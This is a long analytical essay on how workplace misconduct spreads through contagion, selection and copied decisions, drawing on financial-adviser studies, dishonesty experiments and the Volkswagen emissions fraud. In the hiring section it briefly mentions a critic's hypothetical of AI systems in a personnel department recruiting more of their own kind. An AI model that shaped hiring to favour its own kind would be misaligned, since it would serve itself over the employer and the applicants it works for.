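The multiplier also magnifies the effect of a common cause. In the earlier workforce, with moral costs spread evenly from $0 to $1,000, a net gain of $200 led 20% of employees to cheat. If each additional 10% of colleagues who cheat lowers everyone's moral cost by $37, x is 0.37 and the share who cheat settles at about 32%. Raising the net gain by $100 then adds 10 percentage points directly, and about 16 once the influence of colleagues is included.

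This feedback occurs only if people respond to what their colleagues do. Glaeser and colleagues show that if people respond instead to fixed characteristics, such as a colleague's upbringing, the multiplier is only 1 + x, because a person who has changed does not go on to change anyone else. With x at 0.37, the multiplier would be 1.37 instead of 1.59.

### Two stable states

How much one more offender influences colleagues may depend on how many offenders there already are. If so, the same organisation could stay either mostly honest or mostly corrupt. *How corruption may corrupt* (Andvig and Moene, 1990) presents a well-known model of this kind, based on the idea that corrupt officials are less likely to get caught when corruption is common.

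Suppose that 1,000 employees can each gain $1,000 a year by cheating, and that anyone caught loses $5,000. Investigators have time to catch 50 people a year. Cheating pays if the chance of being caught is below 20%, which is the case once more than 250 people cheat.

If 100 people are cheating, each has a 50% chance of being caught and would do better to stop. Each person who stops raises the risk for the rest, until no one cheats. If 400 are cheating, the chance is 12.5%, and honest employees gain by joining in. Eventually all 1,000 cheat, each with a 5% chance of being caught. After any disturbance, cheating therefore dies out if fewer than 250 people are cheating and spreads to everyone if more are.

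To escape from the corrupt state, the employer must be able to catch more than 200 people a year. Once fewer than 250 are cheating, the original investigators can cope again. A short campaign can therefore have a permanent effect, but only if it is large enough. In Wells Fargo's search for simulated funding, an offender's risk of detection fell as the number of offenders rose, which is the weakness that creates the corrupt state.

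The example assumes that everyone would cheat if they expected to gain from it. If 800 of the 1,000 employees would never cheat, the corrupt state disappears, because the other 200 can never bring the chance of detection below 25%. This supports part of the diversity claim, since the honest majority protects the employer without having to notice or report anything. But the majority has to be large, because if only 700 would never cheat, the other 300 could sustain a corrupt state among themselves.

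The gains from misconduct may also shrink as it spreads. Officials who compete for bribes may have to accept smaller ones, which could stop corruption from spreading to everyone. The model is hard to test, because an organisation that seems stuck in a corrupt state may have worse incentives than its neighbours.

### Advisers whose firms merged

To separate contagion from selection and common causes, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham studied financial advisers whose colleagues had changed for reasons unrelated to the advisers' own honesty. These changes came from mergers between American financial advisory firms, which combine some branches but not others.

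In the researchers' illustration, one firm acquires another, and both have branches in Atlanta and Boston. Only the acquired firm's Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct. After the merger, the acquirer's advisers have new colleagues in both cities, but only those in Atlanta are joined by people with a bad record. Both groups go through the same merger at the same firm, so comparing them removes any effect of the merger on the whole firm. The researchers counted the new colleagues' misconduct before the merger and the adviser's own misconduct afterwards. The advisers could not have influenced what their new colleagues did before they worked together.

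Dimmock and colleagues found that financial advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new co-workers had a history of it. They measured misconduct by substantiated customer complaints, most of which involved some form of civil fraud. Typical complaints concern unauthorised trades or excessive trading to generate commissions.

The 2015 draft, which put the effect at 38%, covers 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. In the three years after a merger, 1.8% of advisers committed fraud, so an increase of 37% is only about 0.6 percentage points. Most advisers who joined a branch with a record of misconduct did not offend. An adviser's own record was a much better predictor than the branch's, since 15.2% of those with a record before the merger offended afterwards, compared with 1.65% of the others.

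Dimmock and colleagues checked whether the result could be a coincidence by randomly assigning advisers to branches within their merged firm and repeating the calculation 5,000 times. The real estimate was more than twice the largest random estimate. The effect also remained when they compared only branches of the same firm in the same county, so differences between local economies or regulators are an unlikely explanation.

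Supervision is a more serious rival explanation. A lax manager may have allowed misconduct in a branch before the merger and then allowed it among the newcomers too. In *Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter estimate that differences between supervisors explain at least as much of the variation in branch misconduct as differences between firms.

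The 2015 draft found that new supervisors with a record of fraud did not explain the result, but a supervisor can be lax without having a record. Another of its tests is more helpful. An acquired firm's advisers usually move into the acquirer's branches, where the acquirer's controls presumably stay in force. If controls explained the result, bad new colleagues should have affected mainly the acquired firm's advisers, but the effect was about as large among the acquirer's own. Influence between colleagues is therefore the more likely explanation, although nobody directly observed whose supervisors remained in charge.

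In the draft, the effect also appeared stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, and on advisers who joined a branch larger than their own. These differences would make sense if people learn from those they talk to, but they were significant only at the 10% level.

McQuater reports in *Viral actions* that the researchers found no significant evidence that good conduct spreads. One of them, William Gerken, takes this as a sign that advisers learn from colleagues rather than just conform. Most people behave well, so another honest colleague teaches them little, whereas a colleague who cheats makes them reconsider whether misconduct is worthwhile. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that misconduct spreads. Fewer than 2% of advisers offend, so good colleagues have little misconduct to prevent, and their influence would be hard to detect.

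### How large the multiplier is

According to McQuater, the 37% effect implies a social multiplier of 1.59, so that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases among colleagues. This figure apparently comes from the formula 1/(1 − x), with x set to 0.37. But x should be the number of further offences that each offence directly causes, whereas the 37% is the relative increase in one adviser's risk.

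The multiplier of 1.59 is only a rough guide, because the true figure depends on how many colleagues each offender affects. The draft treated new colleagues as having a bad record if more than 1.14% of them had offended, so one offender was enough in any group of 87 people or fewer. Suppose that one offender joins 20 advisers and raises each one's risk by 0.6 percentage points. That adds 0.12 expected offenders, which gives a multiplier of about 1.14. If the offender affected 100 advisers equally strongly, there would be 0.6 expected additional offenders and the multiplier would be 2.5.

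The true effect of working with offenders may also be larger than 37%. Customers do not notice or complain about every fraud, so some of the branches with clean records must have had offenders too. This would make the difference between good and bad branches look smaller than it is.

### Neighbours who did not pass on violence

*Is Crime Contagious?* (Ludwig and Kling, 2007) found no evidence that violent crime spreads between neighbours. It used data from Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment that randomly assigned 4,248 poor families in five cities to three groups between 1994 and 1997. One group received vouchers to rent homes in areas with little poverty, another received vouchers with fewer restrictions, and the third received no vouchers.

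Moving changes many things about a family's surroundings, so Ludwig and Kling compared the cities. The offer of a voucher for a low-poverty area reduced violence in participants' neighbourhoods most in Chicago and affected racial segregation most in Boston. If violence were contagious, participants' arrests for violent crime should have fallen most where the violence around them fell most, but Ludwig and Kling found no such pattern.

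When Ludwig and Kling ignored the random assignment and compared participants in different neighbourhoods, the same data did suggest contagion. Young men had about 16% more arrests for violence when the local rate of violent crime was one standard deviation higher. This relationship disappeared when they used only the differences that the experiment had created. Families had partly chosen where to live, so the relationship probably reflected those choices rather than contagion. This is a good reason to distrust studies of contagion at work that show only that offenders sit near one another.

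But the experiment was not precise enough to rule out a modest effect. Among young men, the estimates are compatible with arrests rising by up to about a quarter for each standard deviation increase in neighbourhood violence. The results for neighbours and advisers may therefore not conflict.

If there is a real difference, the type of offence probably explains part of it, since most people already know how to hit someone, whereas financial fraud takes some knowledge. Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman's earlier work on excess variance also suggested that social influence was weakest for murder and rape. Ludwig and Kling argue that if people had been learning from neighbours whether violence was worthwhile, or how likely an arrest was, the effect should have appeared within the four to seven years of the study. Gerken thinks that advisers do learn such things from each other, but they may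 have more to learn than neighbours do.

Colleagues also have closer contact than neighbours. An adviser might join an office of a few dozen people. The police districts that Ludwig and Kling used for Los Angeles had about 200,000 residents each, so a family could live in a violent district without knowing any of the violent people there.

The direction of the change may also matter. The vouchers mostly moved people to safer places, so the experiment tested whether peaceful neighbours make people less violent. The mergers also exposed advisers with clean records to colleagues with bad ones. If bad conduct spreads more easily than good, we would expect both results.

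Research on other behaviour also suggests that some habits spread more easily than others. Glaeser and colleagues studied Dartmouth College students who had been randomly assigned to rooms. The students had a weak influence on each other's academic achievement but a strong influence on whether they joined social groups. The multiplier for joining was 1.4 among the eight or so students on a floor and 2.2 among the 28 or so in a dormitory.

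### When misconduct dies out and when it grows

How long offenders remain in place is one of the main things an employer can control. Suppose an offender draws in one colleague every 20 months on average until caught.

| Months until detection | Direct recruits (x) | Further offenders in total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 24 | 1.2 | grows until few potential recruits remain |

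The recruitment rate is invented, but the pattern is general. Slower detection does little harm when x is low but a great deal as x approaches 1. If investigators fall behind because there are more offenders, they take longer over each case, which raises x further and can move the organisation from the honest state into the corrupt one.

Pressure from a sales target would make misconduct spread more easily, because a colleague who is about to miss the target is easier to persuade. Contagion may therefore be weak under a mild target and strong under a severe one, even with the same staff. Misconduct spreads most easily when colleagues know about it and managers do not, or when managers know and do nothing.

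Judging by the mergers, x among financial advisers is probably below 1 on average, so misconduct that spreads between colleagues tends to die out unless something else keeps producing new offenders. A permanent sales target does that, and the new offenders influence their colleagues in turn. Misconduct can also grow rapidly in a few branches even when the average is below 1. Dimmock and colleagues conclude that the penalty for fraud should reflect the offences it encourages in others as well as the harm it does directly.

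Variety among employees can reduce or increase x, depending on how they differ. Employees who will not cheat under any pressure reduce it, because an offender cannot recruit them. Employees who differ only in how many colleagues they must see cheat before joining in can increase it, because each one who joins can prompt the next. A personnel department would find it hard to tell the two groups apart, since both behave well as long as nobody around them is cheating.

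Removing offenders also has a limit, because they can offend again at other firms. Heather Tookes and Emmanuel Yimfor studied 510 mergers and acquisitions of advisory firms between 2011 and 2020. *Employee Misconduct Declines Post-Merger* reports that misconduct disclosures at the acquired firms fell by 17% to 22% over the next three years, largely because advisers with a record of misconduct left. This is consistent with the finding that bad colleagues are a bad influence, because a firm's total can fall even while the remaining offenders affect the people around them. But many of those who left continued to offend at unusually high rates in their new jobs, where they could influence new colleagues.

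## How hiring, promotion and departure make a workforce more alike

A financial adviser who leaves one firm after misconduct and joins another changes the mix of people at both firms, even without influencing anyone. This kind of selection can make each employer's staff much alike even when the country's workforce is very diverse. The first premise of the diversity claim, that employees deviate from their employer's interests in different directions, could then be false within most firms even if it is true across the country.

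People choose where to apply partly by what they have heard about the work and the pay, and the employer chooses among them. Employees who do well by the employer's measure get bonuses and promotions, while those who do badly, or who dislike what it takes to do well, tend to leave. This can make a workforce more alike without anyone intending it. If a bank dismisses people for missing a quota, and forging sales is the easiest way to meet it, the employees who forge sales will stay longest, even if the bank never considers honesty when deciding whom to dismiss.

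### When honest employees leave faster

Suppose a firm has 100 employees, 20 of whom cheat to meet a target. The honest employees often miss it, and 40% of them leave each year, compared with 10% of the cheats. The firm hires replacements from a pool in which 20% of people are cheats.

In the first year 32 honest employees and 2 cheats leave. About 6.8 of the 34 replacements are cheats, so the expected number of cheats rises from 20 to about 25. If c is the expected number this year, next year's is

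0.9c + 0.2[0.4(100 − c) + 0.1c] = 0.84c + 8

The number of cheats, c, stops changing at 50. At that point 20 honest employees and 5 cheats leave each year, and the same number of each replace them. Half the staff now cheat, although only one in five recruits does and nobody's character has changed.

The long-run mix depends only on who joins and how fast each group leaves:

cheats / honest staff = (cheats / honest recruits) × (honest leaving rate / cheats' leaving rate)

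Here the ratio is 1/4 × 4 = 1. If the leaving rates were swapped, the ratio would be 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, and the firm would end up with about 6 cheats. In an industry split equally between these two kinds of firm, the correlation r between two colleagues would be about 0.24. That is not far below the 0.30 in the earlier example of employers offering very different gains from cheating, even though both kinds of firm here hire from the same pool.

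The first firm's staff becomes uniform only if hiring changes too. Departures alone leave it with 50 cheats and 50 honest employees, which is more mixed than at the start. Hiring may change because managers prefer people like themselves, or because honest people hear about the firm and stop applying. If each year's recruits include the same share of cheats as the existing staff, the number of cheats rises until no honest employees remain.

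| Year | Cheats if 20% of recruits cheat | Cheats if recruits resemble the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 29 | 30 |
| 5 | 37 | 51 |
| 10 | 45 | 84 |
| Eventually | 50 | 100 |

The right-hand column resembles the critic's story about AI systems in a personnel department that recruit more like themselves. The two columns are almost the same for the first two years, so an employer would have trouble telling early on which process was happening. Turnover falls from 34% a year to 25% in one case and 10% in the other, which a manager could easily mistake for better morale. Wells Fargo's turnover of at least 30% a year was high enough for a similar change, but it is unclear whether honest employees left faster there.

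Promotion can have a stronger effect than departure. Suppose the firm promotes everyone who meets an ambitious target, and that 10% of honest employees and 50% of cheats do so. Of the original 100 employees, 8 honest ones and 10 cheats qualify, so 56% of the new managers are cheats. If the same chances apply at the next promotion, 86% of senior managers will be cheats. This would badly weaken the fourth premise, that colleagues who don't share in misconduct obstruct it, because managers have the most power to stop misconduct. The example probably overstates the effect, since senior posts also demand abilities that are hard to fake, and a long record of forged sales gives auditors more to find.

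### Advisers who find a more tolerant firm

The best evidence on hiring and departure comes from American financial advisers, whose disciplinary records are public. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and more than 15% at some of the largest firms. A draft with the same title, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), follows about 1.2 million advisers between 2005 and 2015 and counts events such as settled customer disputes, regulatory penalties and departures after allegations.

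Selection matters only if people differ in lasting ways, and these advisers did. Those with a record of misconduct were five times as likely to offend as the average adviser, even compared with others at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. About 38% of offenders then working in the industry had offended more than once, compared with the under 7% expected if misconduct were random.

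The pattern of departures was the opposite of the one in the worked example. Of advisers with new misconduct on their records, 48% left their firm within a year, compared with 19% of other advisers. The average firm therefore does get rid of offenders, which is good evidence that misconduct can be self-limiting inside a firm.

This protection is weaker than the 48% departure rate suggests, because that rate applies only to advisers whose misconduct came to light. Suppose a firm catches each cheat in one year out of ten. A cheat's average chance of leaving is then about 22% a year, only slightly higher than an honest adviser's 19%. If 20% of recruits were cheats, their share of the staff would settle at about 18%.

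Egan and colleagues report that 44% of advisers who lost or left their jobs after misconduct were back in the industry within a year, not much below the 52% for other leavers. The advisers rehired after misconduct earned about 10% less in their new jobs, and their new firms employed more people with misconduct records. To check that this pattern was not specific to people who change jobs, the researchers looked at firms that had closed, where everyone had to find new work. Advisers with recent misconduct again ended up at firms with more offenders than the firms their former colleagues joined.

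Firms that employed more advisers with misconduct records were also more forgiving of new misconduct. At a firm where about 20% of advisers had records, new misconduct raised an adviser's chance of leaving by only about 2 percentage points, compared with 29 on average. Firms with more misconduct in one year also hired more advisers with recent misconduct the next year. Lenient firms therefore hire and keep the offenders that strict firms push out. This makes each firm's staff more alike but changes the industry as a whole much less. Offenders who end up at the same firm can also influence each other.

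Selection explains only part of the difference between firms. About one adviser in seven at UBS Financial Services had a record of misconduct, compared with one in seventy at UBS Securities, which has the same parent company. The first mainly serves ordinary households, while the second probably deals with professional investors, who are harder to cheat and better at complaining. The same advisers might behave quite differently if they moved from one firm to the other.

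This study's closest evidence on promotion is that misconduct was about 50% more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record of it. This does not show that cheating helped anyone get promoted, because those people may have founded the firm or may tolerate misconduct by others.

### Opposite applicants in India and Denmark

Selection begins with who wants a job, and it can favour either honest or dishonest people. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) found that Indian students who cheated in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found the reverse in Denmark.

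In the Indian study's draft, Hanna and Wang (2014), 669 final-year students in Bangalore each rolled a die 42 times in private and earned more for higher numbers. About 34% reported totals so high that fewer than 1% of honest people would get them. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. That difference is small, but the game does seem to measure something relevant to work. Hanna and Wang also gave the game to 165 government nurses whose attendance other researchers had checked at random over two years, and nurses with above-median scores were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent.

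Hanna and Wang suspected that entrance exams might make matters worse. In their model the government pays everyone the same wage k, while the private wage f(A) rises with ability A. A person applies to the government if

k + g(P, C) > f(A)

where g is the benefit beyond the wage, which grows with the person's enjoyment of public service (P) and readiness to profit from corruption (C). Able people give up more private pay, so those who still apply should be unusually public-spirited or unusually corrupt. An exam that picks the ablest applicants could then pick the most corrupt ones. In the model this effect disappears if able people also find the exam much easier to prepare for. In the data, cheating predicted job preferences about equally well among more and less able students, so choosing by ability should neither help nor hurt.

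In Denmark, 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen played a similar game 40 times. They thought of a number, watched a die roll on the screen, and then reported which number they had thought of. A draft of the study, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), estimates how often each student cheated from the number of correct guesses Y:

cheat rate = (6/5)(Y/40 − 1/6)

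An honest student should guess correctly about one time in six, which gives a cheating rate of zero. A student who claimed 20 correct guesses would have a rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers had an average cheating rate of 36%, compared with 46% for the others.

Neither group was uniform. Across the whole sample, roughly one student in six hardly ever cheated and about one in five nearly always did. But a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups of these sizes corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01 between two members of the same group. In the earlier example of a workforce of 100,000, that correlation multiplied the standard deviation by thirty. A modest difference in who applies is therefore enough to matter for a large employer's total, if it carries over to conduct at work.

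Pay is part of the explanation. Danish students who cared most about wages cheated more and were less interested in public jobs, which pay new graduates about 5,000 kroner (around $830) a month less than private ones. Barfort and colleagues also asked students to choose between the sectors at various hypothetical wages. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner more, students who chose the public sector had a cheat rate of 31%, compared with 43% for the rest. The gap narrowed as public pay rose and reversed once the public job paid 10,000 kroner more than the private one. Many poorer countries pay officials more than private employers would, so raising salaries to prevent bribery could attract some people who are more likely to cheat.

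Opportunities for corruption may matter as well. *A Formal Model of Corruption, Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2015) shows how the two countries could be in different stable states. Where corruption is common, public jobs attract dishonest people, who keep it common, and the opposite happens where it is rare. This resembles the earlier model in which corruption lowers each official's risk of detection, but here recruitment keeps each country in its state. The Danish survey cannot test the idea, because all the students faced the same public sector.

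Both studies mostly measure where students want to work, and employers can still reject those students. By the end of 2017, 155 of the Danish participants had started work. The gap in cheating between those in public and private jobs was about the same as in the main analysis, but with so few people it was not statistically significant.

### Whether banks attract cheats or make them

When a firm's staff cheat more than other people, that alone does not show whether the firm attracted cheats or its culture encouraged cheating. In Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Michel Maréchal, an economist at the University of Zurich, called this the key question about finance.

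Some evidence suggests that finance attracts less trustworthy people. BloombergQuint's *They Failed a Trust Test, Then Chose Finance. Any Questions?* describes a study of students who played a game in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. The 75 who later went into finance had returned 14.8% on average, compared with 22.8% for the rest. Matthias Heinz, one of the researchers, told ECONtribute that only 4% of employees move from finance to another industry, so departures do little to correct the mix. However, the game does not measure misconduct, because returning less money breaks no rule.

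Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tried to isolate the effect of culture by experimenting on people who already worked in a bank. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and asked a random half about their jobs and the other half about their leisure. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and could claim about $20 for each winning toss. Because the groups were random, differences in character could not explain a difference between them.

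Employees who had answered questions about leisure claimed to win 51.6% of tosses, which is consistent with complete honesty. Those reminded of their jobs claimed 58.2%, and Cohn and colleagues estimate that 26% of them cheated. The reminder had no significant effect on 133 people from other industries. If the result is right, the same people were honest or dishonest depending on which role they had in mind, and the bank had not filled up with people who cheat whenever they can. The reminder affected core business staff and support staff about equally, but the core staff, such as traders and asset managers, cheated more overall, which selection within the bank could explain.

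In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East, and found no significant effect. Some of the Asia-Pacific bankers said they knew of such research, but the effect was tiny even among those who did not, who averaged 5.3 winning tosses out of ten with the reminder and 5.2 without it. The Middle Eastern result is harder to interpret because a word puzzle meant to check whether the reminder had brought banking to mind gave no sign that it had. Differences in local usage may explain this.

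The banks themselves were a selected group. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) reports that researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Ritter's *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (2019) reports that both research teams thought banks with something to hide would have been more likely to refuse. The bank in the original study had been in several legal disputes over its practices, so both studies could be correct about the banks they tested. The original result is also fairly fragile, since it comes from 128 people and a difference that was only moderately significant (p = 0.033). Stöckl's *Can we tell?* (2015) argues that the original experiment's design allows a different interpretation. It seems safest to conclude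 that a bank's culture may make its staff less honest, but that nobody has shown this for banks in general.

### Honesty at the expense of diversity

Selection can protect an employer, but it does so by making the staff more alike. A firm that hires only people who would never forge a signature is safer because its employees all share that trait. In the adviser data and the Danish survey, the protection comes from dismissing offenders and from work that appeals to honest people, rather than from the variety that the diversity claim credits.

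When an employer rewards results that are easier to get by cheating, selection works against the fourth premise in particular, because the people who would have objected are among the most likely to miss the target or resign. Disciplinary records reveal little about how often this happens, since they list people accused of misconduct, not those who left rather than commit it.

Screening applicants for honesty is an obvious remedy, but it is hard to do. Hanna and Wang found that direct questions about bribery and success at work predicted neither the nurses' absences nor their dice scores, probably because people know which answers sound good. The dice game worked better, but applicants would soon learn to play it honestly if a job depended on it.

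A firm's mix of employees also takes time to change after the reward changes. Suppose the firm in the worked example abolishes its target when 50 of its 100 employees are cheats, and from then on everyone is equally likely to leave. If 25% leave each year, the firm has 27 cheats after five years. If it becomes more pleasant to work in and only 10% leave each year, it has 38. They have less reason to cheat without the target, but they would be the first to cheat if a later manager brought it back.

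## Volkswagen: a few decisions copied into millions of cars

Common causes, contagion and selection all affect how many employees offend, but copying a decision can multiply the harm without changing that number. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, and millions more elsewhere, with software that cheated on emissions tests. Wells Fargo employees had to fake each account individually, but nobody at Volkswagen had to make a separate decision about each car.

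The fullest account of who made the decisions is the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which Volkswagen signed in January 2017. The company agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and using false statements to import cars. It also promised not to contradict the statement of facts, but the individuals involved made no such promise. The statement identifies people by letter instead of name, and Supervisors A to F are all senior employees below the management board. Volkswagen had an interest in keeping the blame at that level, so the statement is good evidence about the supervisors but weak evidence about anyone above them.

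### The test and the software

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The United States phased in much stricter limits from 2004 and applied them in full from the 2007 model year. Before selling a new model, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and, for California, another from the California Air Resources Board (CARB). The manufacturer submits results from a laboratory test in which the car drives on rollers through a published sequence of speeds.

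The manufacturer must also disclose and justify any feature that changes how the emissions controls work. Such a feature is generally a defeat device if it weakens the controls in ordinary driving without a good reason, such as protecting the vehicle from damage. The EPA does not certify cars with defeat devices.

Volkswagen's software recognised the published speed sequences and ran the car in a mode that met the limit during a test. On the road, the car ran with much weaker controls and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

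Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, built a larger engine and cheated in a different way. The engine cleaned its exhaust with a solution of urea and water, and the software injected less of the solution outside the test. Injecting the full dose on the road would have required a bigger tank, which would have taken up trunk space, and drivers would have had to visit the garage more often.

The target that Volkswagen's engineers could not meet was also partly commercial. In 2006 they were designing a 2.0-litre engine for US'07, a project meant to attract American buyers to diesel cars. Their supervisors realised they could not build an engine that would both meet the new limit and attract enough customers. Volkswagen could still have sold a less attractive car or stayed out of the market.

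### Who decided and who objected

The idea came from Audi, which already had software of this kind. On May 17, 2006, a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues by email that the Audi function existed only to beat the test and could "absolutely not be used for US'07". Supervisor F authorised engineers to use the device anyway. That autumn, lower-level engineers, backed by their own supervisors, took their objections to Supervisor B, the head of engine development. At a meeting in November, Supervisor B decided to continue and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

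The team argued about the project again in 2007. On October 5, after a contentious meeting, Supervisor C, who had succeeded Supervisor B, let the work go ahead. The U.S. Department of Justice says Jens Hadler presided over such a meeting and knew the cars could pass only by cheating.

Employees of an outside supplier, the Berlin engineering company IAV, helped design the software. Volkswagen owned half of IAV and was its largest customer, and an independent firm might have refused. Like Volkswagen, IAV later pleaded guilty in the United States.

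These objections support the fourth premise of the diversity claim, that colleagues get in the way, about as well as any evidence from inside a company could. Several people recognised the offence and complained to someone who could stop it. But that person wanted the project to succeed, and nothing in the statement indicates that any of the objectors went to a regulator.

In 2012, parts began to fail in cars on the road. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode for too long, which put stress on the exhaust system. They explained this to Supervisors A and E in separate meetings, and each supervisor told them to destroy the document they had used. The engineers then changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only when they detected a test. They also made detection more reliable by checking whether the steering wheel was being turned, since it stays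 still in laboratory tests. Some employees objected again and asked for a decision from Supervisor A, who approved the change in April 2013.

Volkswagen put the new version into existing cars during routine maintenance and told customers that it would improve their cars. The mechanics who installed it presumably believed this too.

Supervisors B, C, A and D ran engine development for the Volkswagen brand in turn, and all four kept the device. If each had independently had a 50% chance of stopping it, the chance that none would was only about 6%. All four may have been unlikely to stop it, but their choices were also linked, because Supervisor C inherited a project that depended on the device, and Supervisors A and D inherited cars already on the road. Each car sold added to the fine Volkswagen would face if it confessed, so past misconduct made honesty harder, as it did at Wells Fargo, where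 sales targets included fake sales.

### How road tests exposed the device

Outsiders found the discrepancy by measuring emissions in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In the results, published in spring 2014, two Volkswagens emitted up to about 40 times the laboratory limit. The third car, a BMW, did much better.

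Testing two cars was enough to raise the alarm because every car of the same model ran the same software. If instead 1% of cars had each had a separate fault, a test of two cars would have had about a 2% chance of finding one. Copied misconduct is therefore easier to expose than parallel misconduct, but only with the right test, since the standard laboratory test would have passed all 590,000 cars.

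Volkswagen's managers still kept the software secret for about 18 months. In April 2014, a task force gave Supervisor E a presentation that included the possible fines per car. Supervisors A, D and E, among others, decided to appear cooperative while hiding the software. Employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the results, and they offered repairs that did not address the real cause. CARB asked increasingly specific questions and ran its own tests. Regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models, which gave Volkswagen a much stronger reason to settle the matter.

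On August 18, 2015, Supervisors A and D approved a script for a meeting with CARB that would have continued the deception. The next day, an employee ignored the script and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently when tested on rollers. This is the clearest case of effective resistance by a colleague, but it came nine years after the first objections, when the regulators were already close to the answer.

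Supervisor D admitted the defeat device on September 3, and the EPA made the violation public on September 18. In March 2015, Audi employees had told CARB that the larger engines did not have the same problem, and CARB approved the new models the next day. Audi admitted in November that these engines had a defeat device too. The deception had lasted more than nine years, counting from the decisions of 2006.

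Some of the later misconduct spread from person to person. In late August 2015, a company lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was imminent and that they should check what they had. Several took this as advice to delete files before the order arrived, and word reached employees who had not been at the meetings. About 40 people at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, and at least two asked the supplier's staff to do the same. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files. The deletions look more like the Wells Fargo case than the rest of the Volkswagen case does, because each person had to decide whether to delete files, while a single decision put the device in a whole range of cars.

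### Counting the people

It is common to hear that thousands of Volkswagen employees took part. The known cases fall far short of that.

| Group | People | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors in the agreed statement | 6 | Company's admission |
| Dismissed, suspended or otherwise disciplined by January 2017 | 17 | Employer's finding |
| Indicted in the United States in January 2017 | 6 | Accusation |
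| Deleted documents in 2015 | about 40 | Company's admission |
| Convicted in Braunschweig in May 2025 | 4 | Under appeal |
| On trial in Braunschweig since November 2026 | 6 | Accusation |

Volkswagen punished 17 people. It dismissed six, suspended eight and disciplined three in other ways. It dismissed some of the six for failing to supervise others.

Two men were sentenced to prison in the American cases. James Liang, an engineer, received 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, received seven years. In 2023, a Munich court gave suspended sentences to Rupert Stadler, Audi's former chief executive, and two others.

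The longest German trial so far took place in Braunschweig, near Volkswagen's headquarters. Connor (2025), in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*, reports that the court sentenced a former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison and a former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months. Two others received suspended sentences, including the highest-ranking defendant, a former member of the Volkswagen brand's development board. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) names the two men sentenced to prison as Hadler and Hanno Jelden, and links Hadler's conviction to more than 2 million cars and Jelden's to nearly 3 million. According to the trade paper Automobilwoche, the four see themselves as scapegoats.

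These verdicts are still not final. The last of the larger Braunschweig trials opened on November 24, 2026, as the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* reports, with hearings scheduled until December 2028. Prosecutors accuse the six defendants of, among other things, knowing about the device and failing to stop the production and sale of more than nine million cars. The court dropped the case against a seventh defendant, subject to conditions. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until 2015, denies any responsibility. Prosecutors allege that he knew by May 2014, but his poor health has delayed the case against him.

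The rows of the table add up to only about 80 people, even though many people appear in more than one row. According to press reports in 2025, 31 other people still faced proceedings in Germany, presumably including those now on trial. Adding these 31, the Munich defendants and Liang brings the maximum to about 110.

This count includes only people whom the company or prosecutors have identified, so it has the same weakness as Wells Fargo's dismissal rate. Volkswagen's investigators interviewed hundreds of witnesses, but some of those who knew probably kept quiet, and Euronews (2025) reports that prosecutors were still trying to establish how widely known the fraud was inside the company. The true number could be several times higher and still not reach the thousands.

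Two large numbers in the plea agreement may be mistaken for the number of people involved in the misconduct. The fine calculation refers to a unit with "5,000 or more employees", but American sentencing rules use that figure to measure the organisation's size. Supervisor A was in charge of about 10,000 people, most of whom presumably had nothing to do with American diesel engines.

The claim about thousands is plausible only if it includes people who built or sold the cars without knowing what the software did. A worker who fits an engine's control unit cannot see how its software behaves, and Volkswagen told its American dealers that the cars met the limits. These people did nothing they could have recognised as an offence.

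People who knew about the device but did not make the decisions are harder to judge. They include the engineers who wrote the software after their objections had failed and, if the prosecutors are right, managers who could have stopped production. It also matters when people learned of the device. On September 15, 2015, the company lawyer briefed 30 to 40 employees about its disclosure, but some of them may have first learned that the device existed that month.

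### What copying does to the total

In the Volkswagen fraud, supervisors gave instructions and other people followed them. This coordination explains how a few dozen people could deceive a regulator together, but they could affect so many cars only because their decisions were copied into each one.

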